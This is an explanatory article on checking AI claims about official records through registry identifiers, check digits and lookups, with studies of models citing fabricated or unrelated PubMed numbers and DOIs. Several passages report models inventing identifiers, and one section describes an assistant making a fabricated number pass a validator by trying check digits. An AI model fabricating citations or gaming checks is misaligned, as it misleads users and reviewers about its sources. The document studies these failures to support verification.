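# Grounding AI claims about official records in verifiable identifiers and registries

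## Official records, registries and identifiers

AI assistants answer questions about companies, office-holders, court decisions and filings, and they sometimes cite records that do not exist, belong to someone else or are out of date. An *official record* is an entry kept by a body with legal authority, such as a company's registration or a director's appointment. A *registry* is that body together with its database, and an *identifier* is a string that a registry assigns to one thing, such as a company number. *Grounding* a claim means basing it on a record that the assistant has retrieved. The identifier lets someone else retrieve the same record and check the claim.

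Here is a claim about a fictional person and a fictional British company: "Maria Keller has been a director of Alder Bridge Ltd since March 2024." The claim contains two names but no identifier, so a checker would first look up Alder Bridge's company number and then ask six questions.

1. Is the number well formed, with the length and characters that the registry uses?
2. Does it exist, so that looking it up returns a record?
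3. Does that record belong to the Alder Bridge and the Maria Keller in the claim, and not to namesakes?
4. Was the appointment in force for the whole period, from March 2024 until now?
5. Does the content of the record make the claim true, for instance by listing Keller as a director and not as the company secretary?
6. Is the registry itself right?

An assistant could pass the first two with the number of an unrelated bakery.

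### Records that create a fact and records that report one

Some registry entries, which lawyers call constitutive, create the thing they describe. A group of people in Britain can start trading under a name, but they have no company until the registrar registers one. Under the United Kingdom's *Companies Act 2006*, registration makes the founding members "a body corporate by the name stated in the certificate of incorporation", and the certificate is conclusive evidence that the company is duly registered. According to the Act's explanatory notes, the company becomes a legal person, distinct from its owners and managers. German stock corporations and limited liability companies likewise do not exist as such before their entry in the commercial register.

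A company usually appoints a director first and tells the registry afterwards. Under section 167G of the *Companies Act 2006*, the company has 14 days to tell the registrar that a person has become or ceased to be a director, and on what date. Most of that section came into force on 18 November 2025. The law firm Gateley notes in *Company registers and filings* that missing the deadline does not undo the appointment or resignation. Maria Keller could therefore be a director for a while without appearing on the register, or still be listed after resigning.

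A German case shows how far apart the dates can be. The law firm FGvW, in *Application for registration by a limited liability company managing director*, describes shareholders who resolved on 11 April 2023 to appoint a new managing director from 1 May. The notary forwarded the application to the register on 4 May. The register court rejected it, holding that the new director had not yet had authority to sign it. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm disagreed on 15 June, six weeks into the appointment.

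Creating a fact and reporting it are not always separate. A company's first directors take office on incorporation, so for them the papers at the registry do more than report. Under Irish law, in the text published by Ireland's Law Reform Commission, naming someone as a director in the company's constitution is void unless the statement filed for registration names the same person. Britain has also attached penalties to late reports. A new director whose appointment is not notified within the 14 days is still a director, but a 2023 provision, which Better Regulation reproduces under the title *Prohibition on acting unless directorship notified*, bars them from acting until the company gives notice and makes it an offence to act before then.

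This difference determines how much a missing entry proves. If Alder Bridge Ltd isn't in the register, no such British company exists, unless the search was faulty. If the register lists the company but not Maria Keller, the claim about her appointment is in doubt but could still be true, because an appointment made last week might not appear yet.

### How identifiers are designed

Names are poor identifiers because two companies in different countries can share one, and a company can change its own. An identifier scheme replaces the name with a string and sets rules for that string.

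*Uniqueness* means that an identifier never refers to two things within the same scheme. Company 3031657 in Delaware and company 3031657 elsewhere may be unrelated. Guaranteeing that one thing never has two identifiers is harder, and good schemes have a procedure for retiring the extra one.

The DOI Foundation, which oversees the identifiers on most scholarly articles, counts an identifier as *persistent* if it exists and works in services outside the issuer's direct control, with no stated time limit. Persistence also rules out *reuse*. If a registrar gave a dissolved company's number to a new company, every old statement about the first would refer to the second, with no sign of the change. Web addresses have this weakness because a domain name can pass to whoever buys it next.

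Designers also have to decide whether an identifier should carry meaning. British company numbers carry a little, such as the prefix SC for Scotland. The DOI Foundation's policy treats the identifier as a "dumb number" from which nobody should infer anything. The argument for meaningless (or *opaque*) identifiers is that they should stay the same when facts change. A number that encoded a company's home town would become false when the company moved. Meaningful identifiers are easier for people to read, and errors in them are easier to spot.

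To *resolve* an identifier is to look it up and get back the record it points to, and the service that does this is a *resolver*. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, give a compact definition. They have versions of AI models in mind, but it fits companies just as well. Resolution is a mapping

$$r: I \to S \cup \{\bot\}$$

from the set of identifiers $I$ to the set of things $S$, plus the symbol $\bot$ for "nothing there". The mapping is stable for an identifier $i$ over a context $C$ (a span of time, a country, a group of users) if every lookup within $C$ gives the same result. A claim about the thing behind $i$ is *bound* if the mapping is stable over the context in which people will use the claim and $r(i) \neq \bot$. A later reader can then recover what the claim was about, though not whether it was true.

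The definition does not specify what makes an identifier stable. Software engineers can name a file by a hash, a string that a program computes from the file's contents, so the name is tied to those contents by construction. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a DOI is instead stable because of social and contractual commitments. Likewise, a company number identifies Alder Bridge only because of the registrar's practice.

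A registry that deleted its defunct entries would break every old reference to them. A persistent scheme keeps the identifier and changes what it returns. The DOI Foundation's *Persistence as a Design Feature of the DOI System* sets the minimum for a withdrawn article as a page stating that the object is no longer available. A British court can restore a dissolved company to the register, and if another company has taken its name in the meantime, the restored company can return with its registered number as its name. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, it then has 14 days to choose a new one.

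### The DOI and its resolver

The Digital Object Identifier (DOI) labels articles, books, datasets and other works. Paul (2026) reports in *Beyond Metadata* that 290 million DOIs were on record in 2024. A DOI entry is not an official record in the sense above, because no statute backs it, but the DOI system has the best-documented resolver of the four systems described here and is a good baseline for comparing the other three.

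A DOI, such as 10.1000/1, has a prefix beginning with 10, followed by a slash and a suffix. The DOI Foundation's *Numbering* traces the syntax from an American standard of 2000 to the international standard ISO 26324. The foundation leaves the assignment of DOIs to agencies it accredits, including Crossref for journal articles and DataCite for research data, as the metadata organisation Dublin Core explains.

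The DOI Foundation's *Resolution* (2017) describes what happens when someone follows a DOI link:

1. The browser sends the DOI to a proxy server that the foundation provides.
2. The proxy queries the Handle System, the network of servers underneath. A central registry of prefixes shows which local service holds the full record.
3. That service returns the record, a list of typed values. One of them is normally a web address.
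4. The proxy redirects the browser to that address, and the browser fetches the page directly from the publisher.
5. If the Handle System has no such DOI, the proxy displays a page headed "DOI Name Not Found".

Software can request a DOI's record from the proxy instead of following the redirect. For 10.1000/1, the response contains a response code, the DOI, and two values: an administrative entry dated April 2000 and a web address dated September 2004. The later date on the address fits the design, which lets the location change while the identifier stays the same. Only the registrant, or an organisation acting for it, may edit the record. The proxy caches responses for up to 24 hours, so a correction can take a day to appear unless the request includes a parameter that bypasses the cache.

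Step 5 makes it easy to check whether a DOI exists. A successful lookup shows only that somebody registered something under that DOI. The checker has to read the title and authors in the metadata separately to find out whether it is the article the assistant described.

### The Legal Entity Identifier

During the 2008 financial crisis, regulators found that they had no common code for identifying the firms on either side of a trade. The G20 governments backed the creation of the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) in response, and the first LEIs appeared in December 2012. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the system and leaves registration and renewal to local operating units. GLEIF lists the data company Bloomberg as one of these units.

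An LEI has 20 characters. GLEIF's own is 506700GE1G29325QX363. The first four characters, 5067, identify the issuer, and the next fourteen identify the organisation. The last two are check digits, which a program computes from the other eighteen so that typing errors can be detected.

GLEIF's data dictionary (2025) lists the fields in the record behind each LEI. Besides the organisation's legal name and addresses, these include its home registry and its number there. A code identifies the registry, taken from a list that GLEIF maintains of more than 1,050 registers and similar sources in 232 jurisdictions. A checker can therefore use an LEI to find the underlying record in the national registry. The registry fields are optional, so this is not always possible.

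Two status fields are easy to confuse. The entity status describes the organisation. ACTIVE means that it was legally registered and operating at the last report or update, and INACTIVE means that it no longer is, because it closed, merged or was found to be illegitimate. The registration status describes the LEI itself. According to the documentation page *gleif_entities*, LAPSED means that nobody renewed the registration on time, RETIRED that the entity ceased operating without a merger, MERGED that another entity absorbed it, ANNULLED that the registration was erroneous or invalid, and DUPLICATE that the organisation already had an LEI, so people should stop using this one. An assistant that reads LAPSED as "this company has closed" is mistaken. A draft glossary on the Finnish government's Suomi.fi service warns against that reading and adds that a lapsed code remains valid as an identifier.

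When one organisation replaces another, a successor field holds the new organisation's LEI. The record can also list events such as a change of name or an insolvency, each with the date it took legal effect and the date the LEI system recorded it. GLEIF makes the recording date mandatory, understandably, since the system always has it. The effective date is optional, even though it is the one needed to establish what was true in a given month.

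The LEI provides little information about Maria Keller. A small company that trades no securities may never have applied for an LEI, and LEI records do not list directors.

### Company numbers and ISO 8000-116

For most companies, the most important identifier is the national one. Part 35 of the British Act, *The registrar of companies*, requires the registrar to allocate a number to every company and lets the registrar decide its form. British company numbers usually stay the same, but the registrar may change existing ones when adopting a new form. For three years after such a change, a company can meet its duty to disclose its number with either the old one or the new one. France's nine-digit SIREN number, which ends in a check digit, stays the same for the life of the business.

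A bare company number is ambiguous outside its own registry. The standard ISO 8000-116 deals with this by putting the registry in front of the number, and calls the result an authoritative legal entity identifier. It has three elements, as ISO (2019) sets out: a prefix for the country or region, a sub-domain for the register, and the number that the register assigned. ECCMA, a standards association incorporated in Delaware, uses itself as the example in *ALEI Prefixes* (2018), a guide to a draft of the standard. The country code for Delaware is US-DE, the register is the Business Entity Register, or BER, and ECCMA's number there is 3031657. Together they make

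US-DE.BER:3031657

France needs only a country code and the register's initials, FR.RC, but most of the guide deals with countries that need more. In Germany, local courts keep the commercial registers, so the prefix for Aachen identifies the state, the court and the register: DE-NW.AAC.CR. Qatar has two registers with the same initials, so ECCMA adds the issuing body's initials to distinguish them. The 2018 draft included the register's initials in the prefix, but the final standard makes them a separate element.

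The scheme combines both kinds of string. The part before the colon tells a person where to look, and the registry chooses the number after it. The scheme has no resolver, and the standard, which ISO confirmed in 2025, leaves resolution methods and query syntax out of scope. Someone with a DOI can look it up through a single proxy, but someone with US-DE.BER:3031657 knows to look in Delaware and still has to find the state's search page and learn how it works.

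### Identifiers for laws and judgments

Of the identifiers in this section, the European Legislation Identifier (ELI) is the most descriptive. An ELI is a web address whose parts follow a fixed order set by each publisher. Ireland's Law Reform Commission uses this pattern for its updated texts. Its address for section 25 of the Companies Act 2014 contains the letters "eli", followed by the year, the word "act", the act's number, the section, the version and the language. The publisher's own web server resolves the address, so no separate resolver is needed, and the identifier lasts as long as the publisher keeps the domain and the pattern. For judgments, the European Case Law Identifier (ECLI) joins five parts with colons: the letters ECLI, a country code, a court code, the year and a serial number.

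The version part of an ELI matters because the law under a given section number can change. A later statute inserted section 167G, on notifying directors, into the *Companies Act 2006*. The insertion took effect for some purposes in October 2023 and for most others in November 2025, with a few paragraphs held back even then. An assistant that cites "section 167G" without a date does not identify which version of the law it is citing.

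A readable pattern also makes false addresses easy to produce, because anyone who knows it can write the address of a section without looking it up, whether or not Parliament ever passed that section.

### People mostly have no public identifier

Half of the claim about Maria Keller concerns a person, and that half is harder to verify because most registries publish no stable identifier for individuals that works in any other registry.

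Britain comes close to having a public identifier for company directors. Section 1082 of the *Companies Act 2006* allows regulations that give directors unique identifiers, and allows the registrar to replace or discontinue them. Companies House, the British company registry, now issues an 11-character personal code to each person who verifies their identity, and a director of several companies uses the same code for all of them. But the holder has to keep the code safe, and Companies House will cancel it and issue another if it leaks. The software company Inform Direct, in *What is a Companies House personal code?*, tells its customers to treat the code like a password. It also notes that the public register does not show the code, so only the registrar can use it to identify a director.

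OpenCorporates, a company that republishes registry data, describes an older, publicly visible number in its *Data dictionary officers*. In 204942900001, for example, the first eight digits stand for the person and the last four count changes of address. Companies House asserts that entries with the same first eight digits belong to the same person. The full number doesn't work as a key for a person, because the last four digits can differ between that person's companies. OpenCorporates has these fields for British data only.

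Elsewhere a checker has to work with a name, a correspondence address and perhaps a month and year of birth. Even the registry, which has more information, can fail to identify someone. When a company asks to remove a duplicate entry for an officer, Companies House looks for the name and date of birth, and according to Inform Direct's *How do I remove a duplicate Officer or PSC*, it sometimes rejects the filing because two people match. Companies House doesn't show the public the full date of birth or home address of people who control companies. Privacy is a good reason to withhold these details, but their absence makes namesakes harder to tell apart.

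Some narrow fields do have identifiers for individuals. Researchers can obtain an ORCID, a 16-digit number that they keep when they change employers. Paul reports over 21 million ORCIDs by 2024, with take-up at German research institutions ranging from 41% to 89%. The LEI system has a category for sole proprietors. ISO 8000-116 covers individuals in principle, but ECCMA's example is a person whose identifier comes from a Californian birth certificate, and that does not help identify the people on a list of directors.

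### How a language model produces an identifier

A language model writes text in tokens, which are short pieces of words or numbers. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and software picks one. It writes a company number the same way, a few digits at a time.

*Parametric memory* is what a model can state from its trained weights without looking anything up. Training text contains many company numbers and DOIs, so a model learns their format very well, including the usual length, the letters that may come first, and the slash after a DOI's prefix. It learns which number belongs to which name only if the two appeared together often enough. It may therefore give the DOI of a famous paper correctly. For a small firm such as the invented Alder Bridge, the pairing may have appeared once or never, but the model still assigns a probability to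 every possible next digit, so it will produce a number in the right format unless it declines to answer. An identifier that the model produces this way, without having read it in any source, is a *fabricated identifier*, even if it happens to exist.

Readers can't tell from the text alone whether a model remembered a number or made it up. The problem is worst for opaque strings such as company numbers. A model can often work out a half-remembered name from context, but it can only get a forgotten digit of a company number from the registrar's list.

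The other place a number can come from is the model's input. An assistant with access to a registry can send a *tool call*, a structured request to outside software, and receive the record as text. The model then only needs to copy the number. Copying is much more reliable than recall, and a few lines of code can check it by comparing the number in the answer with the retrieved record, character by character, which isn't possible with a model's weights. The model may still drop a digit from a long string or take the number from a neighbouring row in a list of results. And if a search for "Alder Bridge" returns three companies with similar names, the model can copy a number correctly but still name Maria Keller as a director of the wrong one.

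## Check digits and what they can detect

People typing long numbers tend to get one character wrong or swap two neighbouring ones. In a plain serial number, the result often looks just as valid as the original. A check digit exposes most of these errors, and anyone can recompute it without contacting the registry.

Some registries, such as the British company register, issue numbers without check digits. A checker given a company number for the invented Alder Bridge Ltd can test only its length and characters before looking it up. ORCIDs and LEIs do have check digits. Their algorithms differ, but each converts the identifier into a number and checks the remainder after dividing by a fixed divisor. "Modulo 11" means the remainder after dividing by 11.

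### Luhn

Hans Peter Luhn, a scientist at IBM, devised this algorithm in the 1950s for a hand-held mechanical device. Payment cards use it, and so do Swedish company numbers. To compute the check digit:

1. Start at the right-hand end of the number and double every second digit, beginning with the last.
2. If a doubled digit exceeds 9, subtract 9.
3. Add up all the digits, including those that did not change.
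4. Choose the check digit that brings the sum to a multiple of 10.

In 41726, the 6 doubles to 12 and becomes 3, the 2 stays, the 7 doubles to 14 and becomes 5, the 1 stays, and the 4 doubles to 8. The sum is 19, so the check digit is 1 and the full number is 417261.

Luhn's doubling step turns the digits 0 to 9 into 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 1, 3, 5, 7, 9. No two digits give the same result, so changing a single digit always changes the remainder. Swapping two different neighbouring digits also changes the remainder, unless they are 0 and 9, which the doubling step leaves unchanged. Luhn also misses every swap of digits two places apart, because either both are doubled or neither is, and a few replacements of one repeated pair with another, such as 22 for 55.

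### MOD 11-2

The international standard ISO 7064 defines a family of check-digit algorithms. ORCID identifiers use MOD 11-2, where 11 is the divisor and 2 is the multiplier. *Structure of the ORCID Identifier* (Bilder, 2010) set out the design, and a November 2011 revision recommended this algorithm.

ORCID publishes the computation as a few lines of code. The total starts at zero. For each of the first 15 digits, from left to right, the program adds the digit to the total and doubles the result. In 0000-0002-1825-0097, the seven leading zeros leave the total at zero, and the other eight digits change it as follows:

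| Digit | 2 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | 4 | 10 | 36 | 76 | 162 | 324 | 648 | 1314 |

Dividing 1314 by 11 leaves 5. The check digit is

$$(12 - 5) \bmod 11 = 7,$$

which matches the last digit of the ORCID. The formula can also give 10, and the ORCID then ends in a capital X.

Because of the repeated doubling, each digit counts twice as much as the digit to its right. Changing one digit therefore changes the sum by the difference between the old and new digits times a power of two. Neither factor is divisible by 11, and 11 is prime, so the change is never a multiple of 11 and MOD 11-2 detects every single substitution. Swapping adjacent digits $a$ and $b$ changes the sum by $(a-b)$ times a power of two, so MOD 11-2 detects every such swap too. The powers of two repeat modulo 11 every ten places, so MOD 11-2 does not detect a swap of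 two digits exactly ten places apart.

Two errors can cancel each other out. In the example, changing the 1 to 2 and the 8 beside it to 6 leaves the total after those two digits at 36, so 0000-0002-2625-0097 also passes. That number is in the range ORCID assigns from, so it may belong to a real researcher.

### MOD 97-10

The LEI contains letters, so the check first replaces each letter with a two-digit number, from A = 10 to Z = 35. The result, read as one long number, must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 97.

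HWUPKR0MPOU8FGXBT394 is the LEI of Apple Inc., according to LEIKart's *Apple Inc*, an LEI seller's copy of the GLEIF record. H becomes 17, W becomes 32, U becomes 30, and so on, which gives

17323025202702225243081516331129394.

A program can work through a 35-digit number from left to right, keeping only the remainder, instead of dividing the whole number at once. For each character, it multiplies the previous remainder by 100 for a letter or 10 for a digit, adds the character's value, and takes the remainder modulo 97. H gives 17. W has the value 32, so the next step is 17 × 100 + 32 = 1732, which leaves 83. Over all twenty characters, the remainders are 17, 83, 85, 86, 84, 85, 74, 50, 78, 64, 28, 94, 6, 34, 38, 28, 16, 66, 87 and 1. The code passes because the final remainder is 1.

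To create the check digits, the issuer appends 00 to the other eighteen characters, takes the remainder after dividing by 97, and subtracts it from 98. Here the eighteen characters leave a remainder of 66. Appending 00 gives 6600, which leaves a remainder of 4, so the check digits are 94.

MOD 97-10 detects any change of one digit into another digit or one letter into another letter. It also detects any swap of two digits or two letters, however far apart they are in the code. Mixing letters and digits weakens the guarantee. The check misses only three swaps of neighbouring characters, because both orders convert to the same number: B1 and 1B (111), M2 and 2M (222), and X3 and 3X (333).

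Putting a letter where a digit belongs makes the long number one digit longer, and the check misses about 1 in 97 such errors. In Apple's code, misreading the zero as the letter O gives a remainder of 82, so the check detects it. The Research Organization Registry (ROR), which issues identifiers for universities and similar bodies, reduces the risk by using fewer letters. According to its *Identifier pattern*, ROR codes leave out I, L, O and U and end in two check digits from the same ISO standard.

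### How often a random string passes

Some strings of random characters in the right format will pass a check-digit test. Under Luhn, exactly one of the ten possible last digits is valid for any given set of other digits, so 1 random number in 10 passes. MOD 11-2 accepts one of eleven equally likely remainders and MOD 97-10 accepts one of 97, so their pass rates are 1 in 11 and 1 in 97. Software that recomputes an LEI's check digits and compares them with the ones given is slightly stricter, at 1 in 100, because the official procedure never produces 00, 01 or 99.

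About ten out of 1,000 random strings in the LEI format would pass the check-digit test. The test would be a fairly good filter if language models wrote identifiers at random.

### Why models pass more often than chance

A check digit cannot catch a real identifier that belongs to something else, which a model may recall, because every real identifier passes the check. The best measurements of this error come from medical codes. SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary, gives each diagnosis, finding or procedure a number that includes a check digit. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) marked phrases in hospital discharge summaries and asked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the matching codes, with no lookup. Between 14% and 19% of the codes did not exist in the current US edition. Subtracting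 those and the correct answers leaves 41% to 56% of all codes, depending on the model, that existed but stood for the wrong concept.

A check digit would not have caught any of that larger group. It would also have passed some of the codes counted as nonexistent, since these included retired codes and codes from other editions. But the figures for wrong concepts may be too high, because the company behind the study used its own software to produce many of the reference answers.

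Models mostly have to memorise such codes one at a time. Hier (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, compared nine features of terms and their identifiers and found that exposure to the identifier best predicted whether a model would get it right. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) reports that models trained on pairs of terms and identifiers could work out unseen pairs for gene symbols, which carry some meaning, but not for the arbitrary numbers used in two other vocabularies. Company numbers and LEIs are closer to the arbitrary kind.

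A model could also learn the arithmetic, but learning it from examples alone looks hard. Knowing all but one digit of a random number gives no information about whether it satisfies Luhn, because the missing digit decides the result. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on about 10 million labelled numbers, and accuracy stayed between 49% and 51% on a test where guessing scores 50%. Those networks were tiny, so the result doesn't settle what a large language model learns from web text.

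But a language model can read the rule instead of having to discover it. In the same study, Claude Opus 5.5 received written descriptions of ten newly invented check-digit schemes and wrote the weights of a small network for each. All ten networks were exact, as were nine of the ten written by Qwen3.8-27B, an open model.

Computing a check digit without intermediate steps is harder, at least for small models. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B scored poorly for most divisors when asked directly for the remainder of a sum of two numbers. A model that writes out its steps avoids this problem, since the ORCID computation above takes only additions, doublings and one division.

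Code makes it even easier to invent numbers that pass these checks. *SurrogateShield* (2026), a privacy tool that replaces personal data with realistic substitutes, uses an ordinary software library to generate fake payment card numbers. One of its examples, 4532 0151 1283 0366, passes Luhn. The tool also computes fake American bank routing numbers that pass the check for routing numbers.

An assistant with access to a validator can make a fabricated number pass without knowing the algorithm. It can keep the other digits and try each possible last digit, which takes at most ten attempts under Luhn. Telling an assistant to "correct" an identifier that fails the check is therefore a bad idea, because it may change the check digit and leave the rest of the fabrication in place. It is safer to tell the assistant to discard the number and retrieve it again.

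### Copying long strings

Check digits are more useful when a model copies an identifier from a retrieved record, because a copying error resembles a typing error. When Born and colleagues had the models choose from five retrieved codes instead of recalling them, GPT-5.2 produced no nonexistent codes and each Claude model produced one.

Language models copy some strings more reliably than others. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to reproduce strings of 30 to 3,000 characters, with 50 trials for each length and type of string. The models copied random letters almost perfectly but often failed on long runs of the same letter. In one trial, Qwen3.5 was asked to copy 300 b's and returned 79,984 characters.

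The likely reason is that a model, having copied a few characters, finds its place by looking for the same characters in the source and continues with whatever follows them. Those characters appear only once in random text but many times in repetitive text. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in the attention patterns of small models, along with some tracking of position. They also tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on two-symbol strings of 128 tokens or more, many of them full of repeated patterns. The rate of exact copying often fell well below 50% on the longer strings.

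Models also make mistakes when copying long lists of numbers. In *SepSeq* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models had to repeat a list of decimal numbers exactly, and the success rate dropped to 14% once the list had more than 256 entries.

None of these experiments used registry identifiers. A single LEI or ORCID is short, so a model should rarely miscopy one, even if it starts with seven zeros. Copying from a long table of similar company numbers looks riskier, since the table resembles the repetitive text in the experiments. A check digit will usually expose a garbled number, but not one copied correctly from the wrong row. Designers can also keep the long strings away from the model and let it refer to records by short handles.

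### Refuting an identifier and confirming one

A string that fails MOD 97-10 is not a valid LEI, and the checker can reject it without querying GLEIF. Format tests need some care because databases do not always store a number as its registry writes it. Apple's LEI record gives the company's Californian registration number as 806592, while a filing with the California Secretary of State gives it as 0806592. A test that required seven digits would reject the number in the LEI record, even though it is correct.

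A check digit can show that an identifier is invalid, but not that it is correct. The registry may never have issued a string that passes the check, since well-formed strings usually outnumber real identifiers, or it may have issued the string to someone else. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), a study of 100 fabricated citations in papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, includes a reference whose preprint number leads to a real paper with a different title and different authors.

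A cryptographic hash can confirm that a copy of a record matches the original, because it is computed from the record's content and not from the identifier's own characters. Anyone who has a copy of a filing and a trustworthy hash of the original can hash the copy and compare the two. Accidental matches are extremely rare. *CASTILLO* (2025), a dataset of language model responses, labels about 130,000 samples with 64-bit hashes, and the chance that any two of them share a hash is about 1 in 2 billion. The chance would reach 50% with about 5 billion samples. A computer can generate that many on purpose, so hashes meant to resist forgery are longer, often 256 bits.

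Checking a hash also requires the original document, whereas a check digit can expose a bad identifier from the string alone. A model can invent a hash as easily as a company number, and a checker without the document has nothing to compare it with.

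## Whether an identifier exists

An identifier $i$ exists if looking it up in its registry returns a record, that is, if $r(i) \neq \bot$. The test needs access to the registry or a recent copy of its data. Unlike a check digit, it catches a well-formed identifier that the registry never issued.

Suppose an assistant gives an eight-digit company number for Alder Bridge Ltd, a company invented for this example. If the British register has no such number, the assistant made it up or garbled it, and the checker can reject it. A successful lookup proves much less, because the number may belong to another company. The more of the possible numbers the registry has already issued, the more likely a wrong number is to match another company's.

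### Full and empty ranges

Let $p$ be the share of an assistant's identifiers that are right, and $d$ the share of its wrong ones that resolve anyway. If every right identifier resolves, the share of right ones among those that pass the test is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}.$$

When $d$ is close to 1, this is barely more than $p$ because the test removes almost nothing, but as $d$ approaches 0, nearly everything that passes is right.

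PubMed, the American index of medical literature, numbers its records roughly in sequence, so almost any number below the latest one leads to some paper. British company numbers also run in sequence, so a made-up number in the range already issued will often match a company, perhaps one that dissolved years ago.

A DOI's suffix can have any length, so a random string in DOI format almost never resolves, even though hundreds of millions of DOIs are registered. But models don't write random strings, and many publishers build the suffix from a journal code and a serial number, so changing the last digit of a real DOI may produce the DOI of a neighbouring article.

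LEIs use the smallest share of their possible codes. The fourteen characters that identify the organisation give each issuer about $6 \times 10^{21}$ combinations. Even if one issuer had registered a billion organisations, a random code would match one of them about once in six trillion attempts. But this doesn't prevent a model from attaching a real, memorised LEI to the wrong company. So $d$ depends on the kind of error the model makes as well as on the registry.

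### PubMed numbers from memory

In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when nearly every number in the range is assigned. They wrote 36 clinical scenarios about three pairs of nerve and muscle diseases that doctors easily confuse, such as Duchenne and Becker muscular dystrophy. Five models answered questions about the scenarios without a search tool, and the researchers looked up every PubMed number in the answers.

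Four of the models first answered without being asked for citations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 89 references like "Wolfe et al., 2016", none of which identified a specific publication. Three models were then told to cite PubMed numbers for every clinical claim.

| Model | Told to cite | PubMed numbers | Relevant | Real but unrelated | Nonexistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
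| GPT-5.4 | No | 0 | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 0 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-v3 | No | 0 | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 577 | 88 | 455 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 415 | 49 | 331 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | Yes | 163 | 17 | 135 | 11 |

Claude Opus 4.6 gave 577 numbers, of which 543 existed. Of those 543, 88 (16.2%) were relevant. Without the existence test the share was 15.3%, so the test hardly helped, because 455 of the model's 489 irrelevant numbers (93%) also resolved to some paper. If only 1% of them had resolved, about 95% of the numbers that passed would have been relevant. For the other two models, 12.9% and 11.2% of existing numbers were relevant.

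"Relevant" is also a loose standard. A program searched each paper's title and subject headings for words from a list, which included terms as broad as "corticosteroid" and "cardiomyopathy". A paper could pass without having anything to do with the claim, so the share of correct citations was probably even lower.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that such citations are worse than none. A doctor who spot-checks a number finds a real paper and may not notice that it concerns a different disease. In preliminary tests, models also produced some DOIs that did not resolve and others that led to unrelated publications.

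An invented title usually fails a lookup, and is much more likely to fail than an invented PubMed number, because hardly any plausible title belongs to a real paper. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that they fabricated between 14% and 95% of their citations. The rate rose from 28% for papers dated 2000 to 99% for papers dated 2025. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, found a similar weakness in four older models. When they restricted Claude Sonnet to citing papers from a window of recent years, the share of its citations that they could confirm fell from 38% to 12%. Nearly all the citations still carried a year inside the window, so checking only the dates would have missed the problem.

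### Giving the model identifiers to copy

Ahmed and colleagues also built HEG-TKG, a system that supplies the PubMed numbers. Its core is a database of linked facts, called a knowledge graph, which they compiled from 4,512 PubMed records and several medical reference works. A link might connect a disease to a symptom and the age at which it appears, and it includes the numbers of the papers that support it. For each question, the system retrieves the relevant links and passes them to GPT-4.1 with an instruction to keep the citation tags. The answers cited 203 PubMed numbers, all of which existed and counted as relevant.

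Only 37% of the claims in those answers had a number. Ahmed and colleagues still call the system 100% verifiable because it stores the evidence behind each answer. That evidence averaged 199 papers per scenario, and a reader would have to search through them to find the source of one unnumbered claim.

For comparison, GPT-4.1 also answered from passages of text drawn from largely the same sources, and it cited no PubMed numbers. This doesn't establish Ahmed and colleagues' conclusion that traceable citations require the structure of a graph, because the passages contained no PubMed numbers for the model to copy and the prompt asked only for loose attributions such as "per GeneReviews". Passages labelled with their PubMed numbers might have worked just as well, and would be much easier to build than a graph.

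The relevance check also missed some bad citations. One answer cited a paper on myasthenia gravis of the eye muscles for a claim about recovery from Guillain–Barré syndrome, a different disease. To test whether sources supported the claims, as opposed to merely existing, Ahmed and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare 200 claims with the abstracts of the papers cited for them. The abstract supported the claim in 53% of cases, neither supported nor contradicted it in 46%, and contradicted it in two cases. The paper's summary reports 99% agreement, which includes the claims that the abstracts neither supported nor contradicted.

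A model that copies from a database can also copy its mistakes. The researchers planted 15 false medical statements in the evidence, and GPT-4.1 repeated two of them outright. One was that corticosteroids, a standard treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, make the disease worse. A reader could at least discover the error by looking up the attached PubMed number.

### Judging citations without looking them up

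A second model's rating may not show whether an answer's citations are real. Ahmed and colleagues asked three fast, inexpensive models, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku, to rate 108 answers for verifiability on a scale from 1 to 5. The graph-based answers averaged 4.59, the answers from text passages 4.58 and the answers from memory 4.34, even though the answers from text passages and from memory had no PubMed numbers that a reader could use.

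The researchers then repeated the ratings, this time giving the judges a report on which PubMed numbers existed and what the papers were about. The graph-based answers stayed at 4.65, while the other two groups fell to 1.38 and 1.43. Since the judges could take their conclusions almost directly from the report, the second round shows little about their ability. The first round is more informative because it suggests that the judges were rating how well referenced an answer looked. Three neurologists, who did not know which system had written which answer, did see a difference, each rating the graph-based answers 0.67 to 1.65 points higher than those from memory.

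Newer models also classify references more accurately when they can look them up. In *CITECHECK*, Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) asked models to sort physics references into correct ones, real ones with an error, and invented ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 70% correctly from memory and 82% with web search, while GPT-5.4 classified 65% and 74% correctly.

### Fabricated web addresses and dead links

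Assistants with web search mostly cite web addresses. Most possible addresses lead nowhere, so an existence test should work better on them than on PubMed numbers. But lookups commonly fail either because the model invented the address or because the page no longer exists.

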